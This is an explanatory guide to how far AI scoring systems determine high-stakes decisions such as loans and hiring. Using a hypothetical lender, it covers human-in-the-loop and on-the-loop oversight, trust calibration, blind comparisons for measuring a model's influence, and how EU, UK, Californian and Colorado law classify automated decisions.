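# Human and AI roles in high-stakes decisions: classification, human review and transparency

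## What it means for an AI system to make or support a decision

Banks, employers, landlords, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to decide, or to help their staff decide, who gets a loan, a job, a home, a treatment or a benefit. Some of these systems are plain statistical models that turn a form into a score, as credit scoring has done for decades. Others are large language models that read a whole file and write an assessment of it. Such decisions are *consequential*, meaning that they have a legal effect on a person or an effect about as serious, though statutes differ on the exact threshold. Refusing someone a mortgage is consequential, while choosing which advertisement they see usually isn't.

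The *affected person* is the person the organisation makes a decision about. The *provider* develops or supplies the AI system, and the *deployer* uses it (one company can be both). The *reviewer* is the person who makes or checks the decision with access to the system's output.

Suppose a hypothetical lender gets 10,000 loan applications a month. A model estimates each applicant's probability of default (failing to repay) and recommends declining those above 9.1%, which is 2,000 applications. An underwriter, an employee who assesses credit risk, must sign off each recommended decline before the lender refuses the loan. The other 8,000 applications need no signature.

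Who decides here? The lender would probably answer that its underwriters do. To see how far that is true, it helps to separate four things that everyday talk runs together. Suppose the model puts one applicant's chance of default at 14%:

- The *output* is the figure of 14%.
- The *recommendation* is "decline". It follows from the output together with the 9.1% threshold, which people at the lender chose.
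- The *decision* is the refusal, to which the lender commits itself when the underwriter signs.
- The *execution* is whatever the lender then does about it, such as closing the file and sending a letter.

Things can go wrong at any of these points. The estimate may be too high, and a better model would fix that error but not the others. The threshold may be too strict even if the estimate is fine. An applicant at 10%, for example, gets a "decline" at a threshold of 9.1% but would get a loan at 12%. The underwriter may also know something that the model doesn't and sign anyway.

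### Decision-makers and decision enablers

An AI system is a *decision-maker* if its output becomes the outcome unless somebody steps in. It is a *decision enabler* if it gives information, a score or a recommendation to a person who makes the decision. Calling a system a decision-maker doesn't imply that it has intentions or understanding. The classification also doesn't depend on sophistication, so a crude program that refuses every application above a threshold and sends the letters is a decision-maker, while a sophisticated one that only summarises the file for an underwriter is an enabler.

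Most real systems lie somewhere between only supporting a decision and making it alone. In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke describe a spectrum. Near the human end, an AI system only asks questions that make people reflect on their own analysis. Further along, it gathers evidence for and against several hypotheses but recommends nothing. Further still, it does the analysis and picks an option while a human supervises. At the far end, it acts alone. An organisation can also automate each stage of a decision to a different degree, from gathering the information to carrying out the result.

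The lender's model sits much closer to the opposite end of this spectrum than to the enabler end, where the organisation chart would put it, because it does the analysis and proposes an answer before the underwriter has opened the file. Holmberg and colleagues argue that organisations often automate a judgement they meant to support. When the recommendation comes first, the reviewer starts from it and reasons backwards to see whether it makes sense. Their short conceptual paper has no experiment of its own, so it gives a reason to suspect that this happens but no estimate of how common it is. The mechanism is plausible, though, and nothing in the lender's set-up counteracts it.

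### Gates and switches

A person who takes part in these decisions is usually called a "human in the loop". *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that the phrase does more harm than good. Remote-controlled machinery has a real loop, since information comes in from sensors and instructions go back to the machine. A loan decision doesn't go back to the source of the applicant's data. According to the paper, the phrase mostly reassures people, much as "greenwashing" does with environmental claims, and doesn't specify what the human sees, when she can act or whether her actions change anything.

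Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, share much of this complaint but keep the vocabulary and define it more strictly, in terms of cause and effect. A person is *in the loop* if the decision process cannot produce a decision without her contribution. A person is *on the loop* if the process produces decisions by default without her, but she can prevent, change or override them. They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

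A rough way to apply the test is to imagine that the person goes on holiday and nobody covers for her. She was in the loop if decisions stop, and at most on the loop if they continue. Baum and Laux illustrate this dividing line with two neighbouring steps on an older scale of automation levels. At one step, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at the next, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. On the scale, this is only one more increment of machine authority. But if half the staff are ill for a week, cases wait undecided under the approval rule, while under the veto rule decisions go through without anyone looking at them.

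The lender's underwriters are in the loop because no refusal can go out until one of them signs it, even if that underwriter signs a hundred refusals without reading any. If the lender instead sent each refusal after 48 hours unless an underwriter objected, the underwriters would be on the loop and the model would be a decision-maker, even though the staff, screens and model were the same.

The answer also depends on which process is meant. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. Likewise, the lender has a human in the loop for refusals, but not for producing the scores or for the 8,000 applications below the threshold. The lender's claim to have a human in the loop is therefore incomplete unless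 it specifies the process. The choice of process can matter in law too, since the EU's Court of Justice held in the *SCHUFA* case that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

People on the loop can exercise their control at different times:

- *During operation* (Baum and Laux call this synchronous). A safety operator watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard and steps in when one goes wrong.
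- *After operation* (asynchronous). A manager at the lender reads a weekly audit of declines and adjusts the model's settings. This helps next week's applicants and does nothing for those whom the lender has already refused.
- *Before operation* (anticipatory). Someone sets the sensitivity of a car's emergency brake, within limits, because the brake acts too fast for anyone to correct it in the moment.

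Only control during operation can change a particular decision before it takes effect. If the lender held a day's refusals overnight for a manager to look through, that would still be control during operation, despite the delay. Setting limits before operation counts as control only if somebody can look at how the live system behaves and revise them. Otherwise, the limits are just part of the design.

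Baum and Laux add a separate distinction for how the person reaches her judgement, which causal position leaves out. In a complementary arrangement, the person could in principle form the same judgement by independent means. Their example is a judge who weighs a risk score alongside legal reasoning and her own knowledge of the case. In a hybrid arrangement, the judgement could not have the same content without the system, as with a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality overlay. There are many degrees between the two. An underwriter who has worked with the same model for five years may have absorbed its standard for a bad risk, so that she agrees with it even when she tries to think for herself. She would then be a weaker check than a newcomer with the same powers, and the gate-or-switch test would not detect the difference.

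The test also does not show whether anybody is doing the job well, as Baum and Laux make clear. They reserve the term *human oversight* for a person whom the organisation has systematically prepared and who can monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. Their claim that oversight is inherently an on-the-loop role is more debatable. An underwriter who reads a file, sees that the model has missed something and refuses to sign has stopped a bad decision, and most people would call that oversight. Baum and Laux reply that one person may be both an actor inside the process and an overseer of it, but that the roles conflict, because having to keep files moving takes away some of the distance she needs to criticise the model. They suggest having somebody else watch the overall pattern and building in prompts that show the reviewer where her judgement departs from an independent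 benchmark, though they concede that neither measure removes the tension.

An organisation generally wants *meaningful human involvement* from either a gate or a switch. This means that a person with the authority, knowledge, information and time to reach a different decision actually considers the case. The lender's sign-off rule guarantees a signature, but whether the involvement is meaningful depends on how the lender trains, equips and schedules its underwriters.

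### Trust that matches reliability

The underwriters work with a model that they can't fully follow, so how they use it depends a good deal on how far they trust it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, ship navigation, industrial process control and similar systems, gives the standard account of trust. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow, but either can occur without the other. An underwriter may distrust the model and still go along with it because she has forty files to clear before lunch.

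Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. A related term, automation bias, means following a system's output despite available evidence against it. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits. How much to trust an AI system therefore depends on how good that particular system is, and general advice to trust AI systems more or less is not sensible.

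Users also need to know where a model is accurate. Suppose the lender's model is accurate for salaried applicants but inaccurate for the self-employed. An underwriter who trusts it moderately for all applicants is well calibrated on average, but trusts it too little for the first group and too much for the second. Lee and See call this poor *resolution*, meaning that large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust.

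Experience alone may not correct this. Lee and See report that a system's worst behaviour tends to affect trust more than its ordinary performance does, and that first impressions last, so people's trust stays lower when a system starts out unreliable and then improves. The lender also never sees whether the applicants it turns down would have repaid their loans. Its underwriters may hear about bad loans that the model let through, but they will almost never hear about good customers it turned away.

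It is often easier to make people trust a system more than to make the system deserve more trust. Lee and See cite a survey of more than 1,400 people in which a website's credibility depended heavily on features such as its response speed, a postal address and photographs of the organisation. Pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. None of these features makes a system more accurate. If the lender gave its model a more attractive dashboard, the underwriters might well follow the model more often, and applicants would be worse off wherever it was wrong.

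Lee and See advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust", for instance by showing users the system's past performance and how it varies with the situation. They also separate *trustworthy* automation, which performs efficiently and reliably, from *trustable* automation, whose users can tell how far to rely on it. These goals can conflict, because the best performance sometimes requires algorithms that are extremely hard to understand. They suggest that a simpler, less capable system might sometimes be better, but leave that trade-off to further research. Much of their evidence comes from cockpits and control rooms of the 1980s and 1990s, so effect sizes may well differ for an underwriter reading a model's score today, but the argument for matching trust to capability doesn't depend on them.

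Applicants see only a letter, so they cannot calibrate their trust in the lender's process. Any good grounds they have for accepting the process must come from how the lender runs it. A *trust framework* is meant to provide such grounds. It is a set of requirements on roles, oversight, transparency and accountability under which reliance on a system is justified. For the lender, these requirements would specify who may overrule the model, who monitors the overall pattern of declines, what a refused applicant is told, and who answers for a wrong refusal.

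General frameworks offer a starting point. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) is the central part of a voluntary risk management framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is now revising. It divides the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and includes policies that define and distinguish people's roles in working with AI systems and overseeing them. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and processes an organisation uses to control its development or use of AI. Both leave the details to the organisation, so a lender that adopted them would still have to find out how often the underwriters who sign off on its decisions change the result.

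## Find out how far the system determines the outcome

Counting how often the underwriters change the result takes the lender only part of the way. A reviewer may leave a recommendation alone because it is right or because she hasn't looked at the file, and some applicants never reach a reviewer at all. A fuller procedure has six steps:

1. Draw the process from the first input to the effect on the affected person.
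2. Assign each step to one of four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out.
3. Ask what happens if no person acts.
4. Look for people whom a filter or ranking removes before any reviewer sees them.
5. Measure how much the system's output changes what reviewers decide.
6. Label the system as deciding, shaping or informing, separately for each outcome.

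The first four steps take some conversations with staff and a look at the logs. The fifth takes an experiment.

### Map the process

The map should record what staff do on a normal working day, which may differ from the manual. At the lender, software fetches the applicant's credit history and the model scores the application. Applicants who score below the threshold get an offer. The other files join a queue, each with the score and the word "decline" at the top. An underwriter signs or overturns the recommendation, and software sends the letter. The map should also include small details, such as the order of the queue, or a rule that underwriters must write a paragraph to overturn a decline but can agree with one click.

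Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, set out the four stages to help engineers decide which functions of a system to automate and how far. Sheridan and William Verplank had already devised a scale of ten levels of automation in the 1970s, running from no help at all to a computer that ignores the human. But a single level for a whole system hides a lot, because software may gather all the information and still leave the choice entirely to a person. Giving each stage its own level avoids this. For the lender, the result looks like this:

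| Stage | The 8,000 approvals | The 2,000 recommended declines |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Software | Software |
| Analysing it | Model | Model, before the underwriter opens the file |
| Selecting a decision | Software applies the threshold | Software proposes, underwriter signs or overturns |
| Carrying it out | Software sends the offer | Software sends the refusal after the signature |

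Software handles every stage of the approvals. For the declines, a person is involved only in the third of the four stages, after software has completed the first two.

The table shows where the underwriter acts in the process, but not what she does there. Jamieson and Skraaning, who work on human factors, agree with a critic that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that the gap between the models' predictions and real-life observations is frustrating. So the lender can use the stages to see which parts of the process it has automated, but it shouldn't infer from them how carefully its underwriters read.

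### Look for cases that nobody decides

If no underwriter acts, the lender's approvals go out anyway and its declines wait, as the gate-or-switch test showed. But when a process has a deadline, doing nothing usually produces one of the outcomes, most often the bad one. A job applicant whose file sits unread until the employer fills the vacancy has lost the job, just like an applicant who was rejected. A loan applicant who has to pay for a house by Friday is effectively declined if no decision comes by then. It is therefore worth asking what happens to the affected person if nobody acts, as well as what the software does.

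The fourth step is mostly counting. Everyone who enters the process should leave it through either a decision that a person considered or an automated exit that the organisation knows about. The lender receives 10,000 applications, approves 8,000 automatically and sends 2,000 to underwriters, so every application is accounted for. But the count starts with submitted applications. If the lender's website had an eligibility checker that told people with less than two years at their address not to apply, the 10,000 would not include those people, and no underwriter could overrule the checker.

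Rankings are harder to spot than filters because they don't explicitly reject anybody. In the *Key findings* of a report on automated hiring, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. At five minutes each, reading them all would take one person about 830 hours, or 21 working weeks. If such a company ranked its applicants by score, its recruiters would very likely start at the top and stop when they had enough good candidates. If they stopped after 500, the ranking would have decided the outcome for the other 9,500, even though the company set no pass mark and recruiters could in principle have opened any file.

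### What the ICO found in recruitment

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (March 2026) draws on evidence from over 30 employers who talked to the regulator voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. Its key finding is that many employers who use automated recruitment tools are probably relying on solely automated decisions, meaning decisions without meaningful human involvement, although most of the employers thought they weren't. According to its *Introduction*, the ICO contacted 37 employers, reviewed their privacy notices and risk assessments, and watched some demonstrate their tools. It judged that 16 of the 37 were likely to be making automated decisions about candidates, and all 16 have agreed to act on its recommendations.

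The chapter *Meaningful human involvement* explains how the employers and the ICO disagreed about the same hiring process. Typically, a tool gives each candidate a "fit" score based on a written application or a skills test. Hiring managers see the scores on a dashboard and manually choose who goes on to the next stage. The employers argued that this selection was meaningful human involvement. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates, and the employers couldn't consistently show how they had guarded against this when there were many applications.

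In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green, and the manager can read every candidate's answers. She is trained to review them all, but in practice she concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, although the manager clicked on every one. Only successful candidates therefore get a human decision, even though the same manager uses the same tool for everyone.

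The main reason to label outcomes separately is that the same system can determine some outcomes and only inform others. The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* describes a tool that scores job candidates, emails a rejection to everyone below a pass mark and ranks the rest. Managers interview the top-ranked candidates and reject the others by hand without considering every application. The ICO counts both groups of rejections as automated decisions. Only the interviewed candidates get a decision that isn't solely automated, because a manager hires or rejects them based on a face-to-face meeting. The label "decision support" would therefore be accurate only for the interviewed candidates.

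Managers and psychologists often help to set the weights behind an employer's fit score. The ICO says this work cannot change a specific outcome, because they do it long before anyone makes a decision about a real candidate. This seems right, and it applies equally to the people who chose the lender's 9.1% threshold.

The ICO's treatment of screening questions is more debatable. Many employers start with yes/no questions, for instance on the right to work in the UK, and the software rejects anyone who answers "no". The ICO holds that this isn't an automated decision, because the software applies a fixed rule and doesn't evaluate the candidate. That may be a sensible place to draw a legal line. But the software also rejects a candidate who clicks the wrong box, or who answers "no" to a question about a qualification because her equivalent one comes from abroad, and no reviewer will see these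 cases. To find out what determines the outcome, the employer should record these questions as an automated exit like any other.

The ICO's report shows fairly well that an employer's own description of its process is weak evidence of how that process works. The figure of 16 out of 37 can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, because the ICO looked for likely users of such tools, partly through case studies on suppliers' websites. The work was not an audit and didn't examine outcomes or actual harm to candidates. The ICO also gives no figures for how often managers departed from the scores.

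This casts some doubt on surveys that rely on such descriptions. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites government surveys in which 84% of organisations using AI say they check its outputs and only 2% report no oversight. In 2024, only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data, and about 10% of large ones, reported automated decision-making. The assessment infers that the true figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement. But most of the employers in the recruitment work would have said the same about themselves, and the regulator concluded that many of them were wrong. The recruitment report also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. That survey comes from Zinc, which sells background checks, and covers a different population, so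 it can't correct the 1%, but it is another reason not to rely on that figure.

### Measure the influence of the output

The *override rate* is the share of a system's recommendations that reviewers change. In one month the lender's underwriters overturn 40 of the 2,000 recommended declines, or 2% (all figures for the lender are illustrative). The override rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret on its own. A low rate could mean that the model is excellent and careful underwriters rarely disagree with it, or that they accept whatever it recommends. A high rate is ambiguous too, since the underwriters might be correcting the model's errors or adding their own.

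A *blind comparison* helps tell these apart. The lender picks 200 of the 2,000 files at random, removes the score and the recommendation, and gives them to underwriters who haven't seen them. The underwriters approve 30 of the 200, or 15%. The standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200), about 2.5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 20%.

So underwriters approve 2% of these applicants when they see the score and about 15% when they don't. Out of 2,000 applicants a month, that is 40 approvals instead of about 300, so showing the score reduces approvals by about 260 a month, with a range of roughly 160 to 360 from sampling error. The number of people who get a different result may be higher. It is about 260 if all 40 would also have been approved without the score, and about 340 if none of them would have been.

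At a second hypothetical lender, underwriters also overturn 2% of declines, but they approve 3% in a blind comparison. Seeing the score therefore changes only about 20 outcomes a month on balance. Both lenders would report the same override rate to their boards, although the score's net effect is about thirteen times as large at the first.

A few things can spoil the comparison:

- Only recommended declines reach the lender's underwriters, so the arrival of a file gives away what the model thought of it. The lender has to mix in files that the model would approve, and tell the underwriters that it has done so. This also reveals how many of the model's approvals a person would have refused, which the lender otherwise never learns.
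- The underwriters need the same documents and about the same time per file as usual. If they get twenty minutes for a blind file and four for an ordinary one, the difference of 13 points partly reflects the extra time.
- Underwriters who know that no real loan depends on their answer may be more generous than they would be otherwise.
- The comparison understates the model's influence if long-serving underwriters have absorbed its standards and agree with it even blind.

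Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many files, so the lender would need 800 files to narrow it from plus or minus 5 points to plus or minus 2.5.

#### Influence isn't harm

The comparison shows that the score changes decisions, but not that the lender was wrong to refuse these 260 people. Some of them would probably have struggled to repay, and the score kept the underwriters from approving their loans. Others were probably good customers who were refused because of the score. Finding out whether the score improves decisions takes evidence on who would have repaid.

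That evidence takes a long time to collect. Suppose the lender made loans to the 30 applicants whom the blind underwriters approved. About four would default if their true risk of default were 14%, compared with one or two if it were 5%. With only 30 loans, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

#### Two ways to get the same numbers

The comparison also doesn't show how the score affects the outcome, because two explanations fit the data equally well. The underwriters might read every file and, because of the score, reject most of the applications they would otherwise approve. Or they might sign most files without reading them and judge the rest as they would without seeing the score. In that case, if they approve 15% of the files they read and 2% of all files, they read 2/15 of the files, or about 270 out of 2,000.

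The distinction matters a good deal to applicants, because in the second scenario nobody considers most of the cases. The lender can partly tell which scenario applies from its logs, which record how long each file stayed open and whether the underwriter looked at anything beyond the summary page. An underwriter who signed a file after six seconds didn't read it, but ten minutes is less conclusive, because she may have been doing something else while the file was open.

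### Label each outcome

The last step turns all of this into a label:

- The system is *deciding* an outcome if the outcome follows from the output without a person considering the case. This covers outcomes that need no human action and also those that somebody signs without looking.
- The system is *shaping* an outcome if a person considers each case, but seeing the output changes more than a stated share of the results.
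- The system is *informing* an outcome if a person considers each case and the output changes no more than that share.

The lender has to pick the share, and should do so before running the test, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose whichever share gives the more comfortable label. Suppose it picks 5%, or 100 applicants a month among the recommended declines. The model is then deciding the 8,000 approvals. The measured effect on the declines is 13 percentage points, and even the bottom of the range, about 8, is above 5, so the model is at least shaping them. If the logs show that underwriters sign most of the files unread, the right label for the declines is also "deciding".

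The sample has to be large enough to show which side of the threshold the effect falls on. If the blind underwriters had approved 7%, the effect would have been 5 points, plus or minus about 3.5, and 200 files would have been too few to determine which label applies. In that case the lender should test more files, or use the stricter label until it has.

None of the labels is a criticism. Holmberg and colleagues worry about unintended automation, but they accept that much automation may be fine or even beneficial where stakes are low or time is short. The lender shouldn't, however, call a system "decision support" without having checked how far it determines the outcome.

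### Doesn't every useful tool shape decisions?

A sceptic might object that the distinction behind this exercise doesn't hold, because every useful tool influences decisions. A credit report changes what underwriters do, and so does a remark from a colleague. It then seems that either everything shapes decisions, which makes the label meaningless, or one has to go back to asking who signed, which is the mistake the employers in the ICO's report made.

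The sceptic is right that there is no natural line. But influence comes in degrees, and the lender can measure a credit report's influence in the same way as the model's, by hiding it from reviewers and seeing what changes. A 5% threshold separates 4.9% from 5.1% somewhat arbitrarily, but it also separates 1% from 60%, which the lender has good reason to treat differently. Because the threshold is a choice, the lender should record it and explain the reasons for it. A lower threshold makes sense where a mistake would do the affected person more harm.

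Asking how far a system determines the outcome works better than asking whether the decision is automated. The ICO's impact assessment cites a 2024 Bank of England survey in which 55% of UK financial firms' AI applications involved automated decision-making, though only 2% of those uses were fully autonomous. A test of full autonomy would put almost all of these systems in the same category as a spreadsheet, while a test of any automation would group credit scoring with many trivial uses. British central government already uses a test between these two. Departments must publish details of algorithmic tools that have a "significant influence" on decisions with public effect, and the register listed more than 100 systems in November 2025. Departments have to judge what counts as significant because there is no numerical threshold, but the requirement shows that a government can apply a rule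 based on degrees of influence.

The threshold doesn't answer one version of the objection. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that an AI system's authority often begins before any final decision, because the system helps to define what the decision is about. Merit becomes a score, risk becomes a probability, and opportunity becomes an eligibility threshold. Ji's paper is philosophical and mostly concerns how AI affects people's choices about their own lives, but the point also applies to the lender. Its underwriters use a form that collects the model's inputs, and they work for an employer that treats the probability of default as what matters. Hiding the score changes neither of these. If using the model has led everyone at the lender to think of a good applicant as one with a low probability of default, then the underwriters who can't see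 the score think so too, and the comparison will miss that part of the model's influence.

No experiment of this size would capture it. The lender can at least add it to the map from the first step by recording what the model predicts, which stand-ins it uses for things it can't observe, who chose them, and when somebody last asked whether they were the right ones.

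## Check which side of the legal line the system falls on

The lender now knows that its model decides the approvals and at least shapes the declines, but no statute uses these labels. Data protection law in the EU and the UK is mainly concerned with decisions in which no person was really involved. Colorado's new law covers any output that makes more than a trivial difference to a decision, and the EU's AI Act classifies systems mostly by their purpose. The same model, with the same underwriters, can therefore fall under one law but not another. Suppose the lender takes applications from the EU, the UK, California and Colorado.

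### "Solely automated" decisions in the EU

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this right as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. An organisation may take such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented.

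Under 2018 guidelines from European data protection authorities, a person's involvement in a decision counts only if she has the authority and competence to change it and considers the relevant data. The lender therefore can't avoid the word "solely" by paying somebody to click "confirm" on every file. Its 8,000 approvals are solely automated, and so is every decline that an underwriter signed without reading.

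The Court of Justice extended the prohibition in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

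The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. Its main reason was that applicants could otherwise be left without an explanation of the score. If only the refusal counted as a decision, the bank would have to explain it without knowing how the agency had calculated the score, and the agency would have no duty to tell the applicant.

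If the lender bought its default estimates from an agency, the agency might be making automated decisions about the lender's applicants, even if an underwriter signed every refusal. The Court gave no figure for "strongly", but the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The lender's underwriters follow 98% of recommended declines, which seems close to "almost all".

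However, this figure only measures agreement. The second lender from the blind comparison also has a 98% figure, but its underwriters would refuse nearly all of these applicants even if they didn't see the score, so it would be odd to say that they draw strongly on it. The judgment doesn't settle how a court should treat such a lender.

If the lender built the model itself, the SCHUFA ruling doesn't apply directly. The same company calculates the score and refuses the loan, so the gap that worried the Court doesn't arise. The system's legal status then depends on whether the underwriters' involvement is real.

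Regulators and courts have since applied Article 22 to credit checks. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) mentions an Austrian ruling of September 2025 against automated credit scoring indicators. It also mentions that a Berlin court in August 2026 upheld an order against a solar company that had run automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

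### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000 for making automated decisions about its drivers. This is by far the largest fine in an Article 22 case. Sterling, in the Reuters report *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, ranks it as the second-largest fine under the GDPR so far.

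The case began in France in 2020, when the human rights association La Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French data protection authority. The Dutch data protection authority investigated because Uber has its main European establishment in Amsterdam. The Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in 2024 for transferring their data outside the EU.

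The latest fine covers conduct from 2018 to 2022. Uber's software tracked drivers' behavior and customer ratings. It temporarily suspended accounts flagged for possible fraud, for instance because a driver seemed to have taken a detour to inflate the fare. Low ratings could lead to temporary or permanent deactivation. The AP found that no human intervened in these decisions. The decisions were significant because a driver with a blocked account can't earn anything from the platform. The AP also found that Uber hadn't adequately told drivers about the automated decisions.

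Uber disputes part of this account. According to Sterling, the company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it didn't make them permanent without human review. The AP says that computers sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings, but Uber says it never automated permanent deactivations. Uber told the trade publication Just Auto that the AP had examined historic policies "that were discontinued years ago", and it has appealed.

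The dispute over permanent deactivations is factual, so records of who reviewed each case before the account was closed should settle it. If Uber wins that point, the temporary suspensions would still be in dispute. Uber would probably have to argue that a short loss of access isn't significant enough for the law to apply, which is hard to maintain when a driver depends on fares for a living.

Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That works out to about €6.5 million per driver, but 126 is the wrong number to divide by because it covers only one year and leaves out drivers Uber suspended for suspected fraud. The AP based the fine on turnover, which the GDPR allows up to a cap of 4%. PPC Land puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's turnover of roughly €44.5 billion. It also cites a May 2026 analysis that found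 nearly 40% of all announced GDPR fines, by value, had been annulled or were being challenged, so Uber may well end up paying less.

The case was legally easy because the AP found that nobody had looked at the decisions, so it didn't have to ask whether somebody had looked carefully enough. The lender therefore can't tell from the fine how a regulator would treat an underwriter who signs after six seconds. The AP's 2025 consultation draft on human intervention is a better indication. In it, the AP argued that assessors must have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when warranted.

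### What counts as a real reviewer in the UK and California

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The bigger change is that UK organisations may generally make such decisions as long as they provide safeguards, such as a way to contest the outcome. Restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records, and organisations can't rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes that the law approves in advance. For most UK loans, the lender may therefore automate the decision, and the test determines which safeguards it must give the applicant.

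The regulator's draft guidance of March 2026, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), has five criteria for meaningful involvement. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can have an actual impact on the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
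- take into account the data and factors on which the decision was based.

These criteria apply to each decision separately, which is why the ICO rejects spot checks. If the lender sent its refusals automatically and a manager checked one in twenty, 1,900 of the 2,000 would still have no human involvement. The review also has to come before the decision takes effect, so letting applicants appeal afterwards doesn't change the classification.

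Organisations must also consider how far a decision relies on profiling, meaning automated analysis that evaluates a person, because the ICO says profiling is often complex, which makes it hard for a reviewer to explain or challenge the result. In the ICO's example of real human involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. This is much simpler than a loan decision, since the manager can check whether the employee arrived at 9:20. An underwriter who sees only that an applicant has a 14% chance of default can't check that figure in the same way, so the lender would have to give her much more information than the score.

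The California Privacy Protection Agency has written a similar test into its regulations on automated decision-making technology. They cover technology that a business uses to "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making, which means using its output to decide without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if she:

- knows how to interpret and use the output;
- reviews and analyses the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision;
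- has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

All three conditions must hold. The lender's underwriters have the authority and, after some training, probably the knowledge. But underwriters who sign without opening the file fail the second condition, and so do those who read only the score when the bank statements are one click away.

Most of the lender's Californian applicants won't benefit from this test, because the privacy law behind the regulations exempts personal information that is subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law. That includes what people tell a lender when they apply for a personal loan. A compliance officer who checked only the regulations' list of covered decisions, which includes lending, would miss this exemption.

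The exemption applies to the data, not the company. The federal law protects customers who borrow for personal, family or household purposes, so California's regulations may well cover a sole trader's application for a business loan. They can also cover the lender's own hiring.

### Colorado's influence test

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaced an earlier AI law before it took effect, covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, regardless of how good the reviewer is. The output must both be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in the decision and affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how somebody makes the decision. Incidental and clerical uses don't count.

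The lender's model meets both conditions for the declined applications, even if the underwriters read every page. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner concludes in *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) that the law has "no categorical human-review exception". CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, complained that this threshold is much lower than California's, which is true. Human review matters in Colorado mostly after a refusal, when the applicant can ask for it.

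In its interim draft rules of 6 October 2026, the Colorado Department of Law proposed presuming that a system's output materially influenced a decision if the output was about the applicant, the decision-maker looked at it, and the outcome was consistent with it. National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* gives an example from the draft in which an employer's tool scores candidates for promotion. The presumption applies even though the manager interviews all the candidates and reads their files. Employers could rebut it, for instance with evidence that the reviewer independently examined substantial information.

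In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. It applies simply because a trained reviewer agrees with the tool, even if the reviewer reached the same conclusion on independent grounds. By this argument, an accurate tool is more likely to be covered than an inaccurate one.

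The lender's figures partly support this. The presumption would cover the 1,960 refusals a month in which the underwriter agreed with the model. But in the blind comparison, underwriters refused 85% of such applicants without seeing the score, so the score probably didn't change the result for most of the 1,960.

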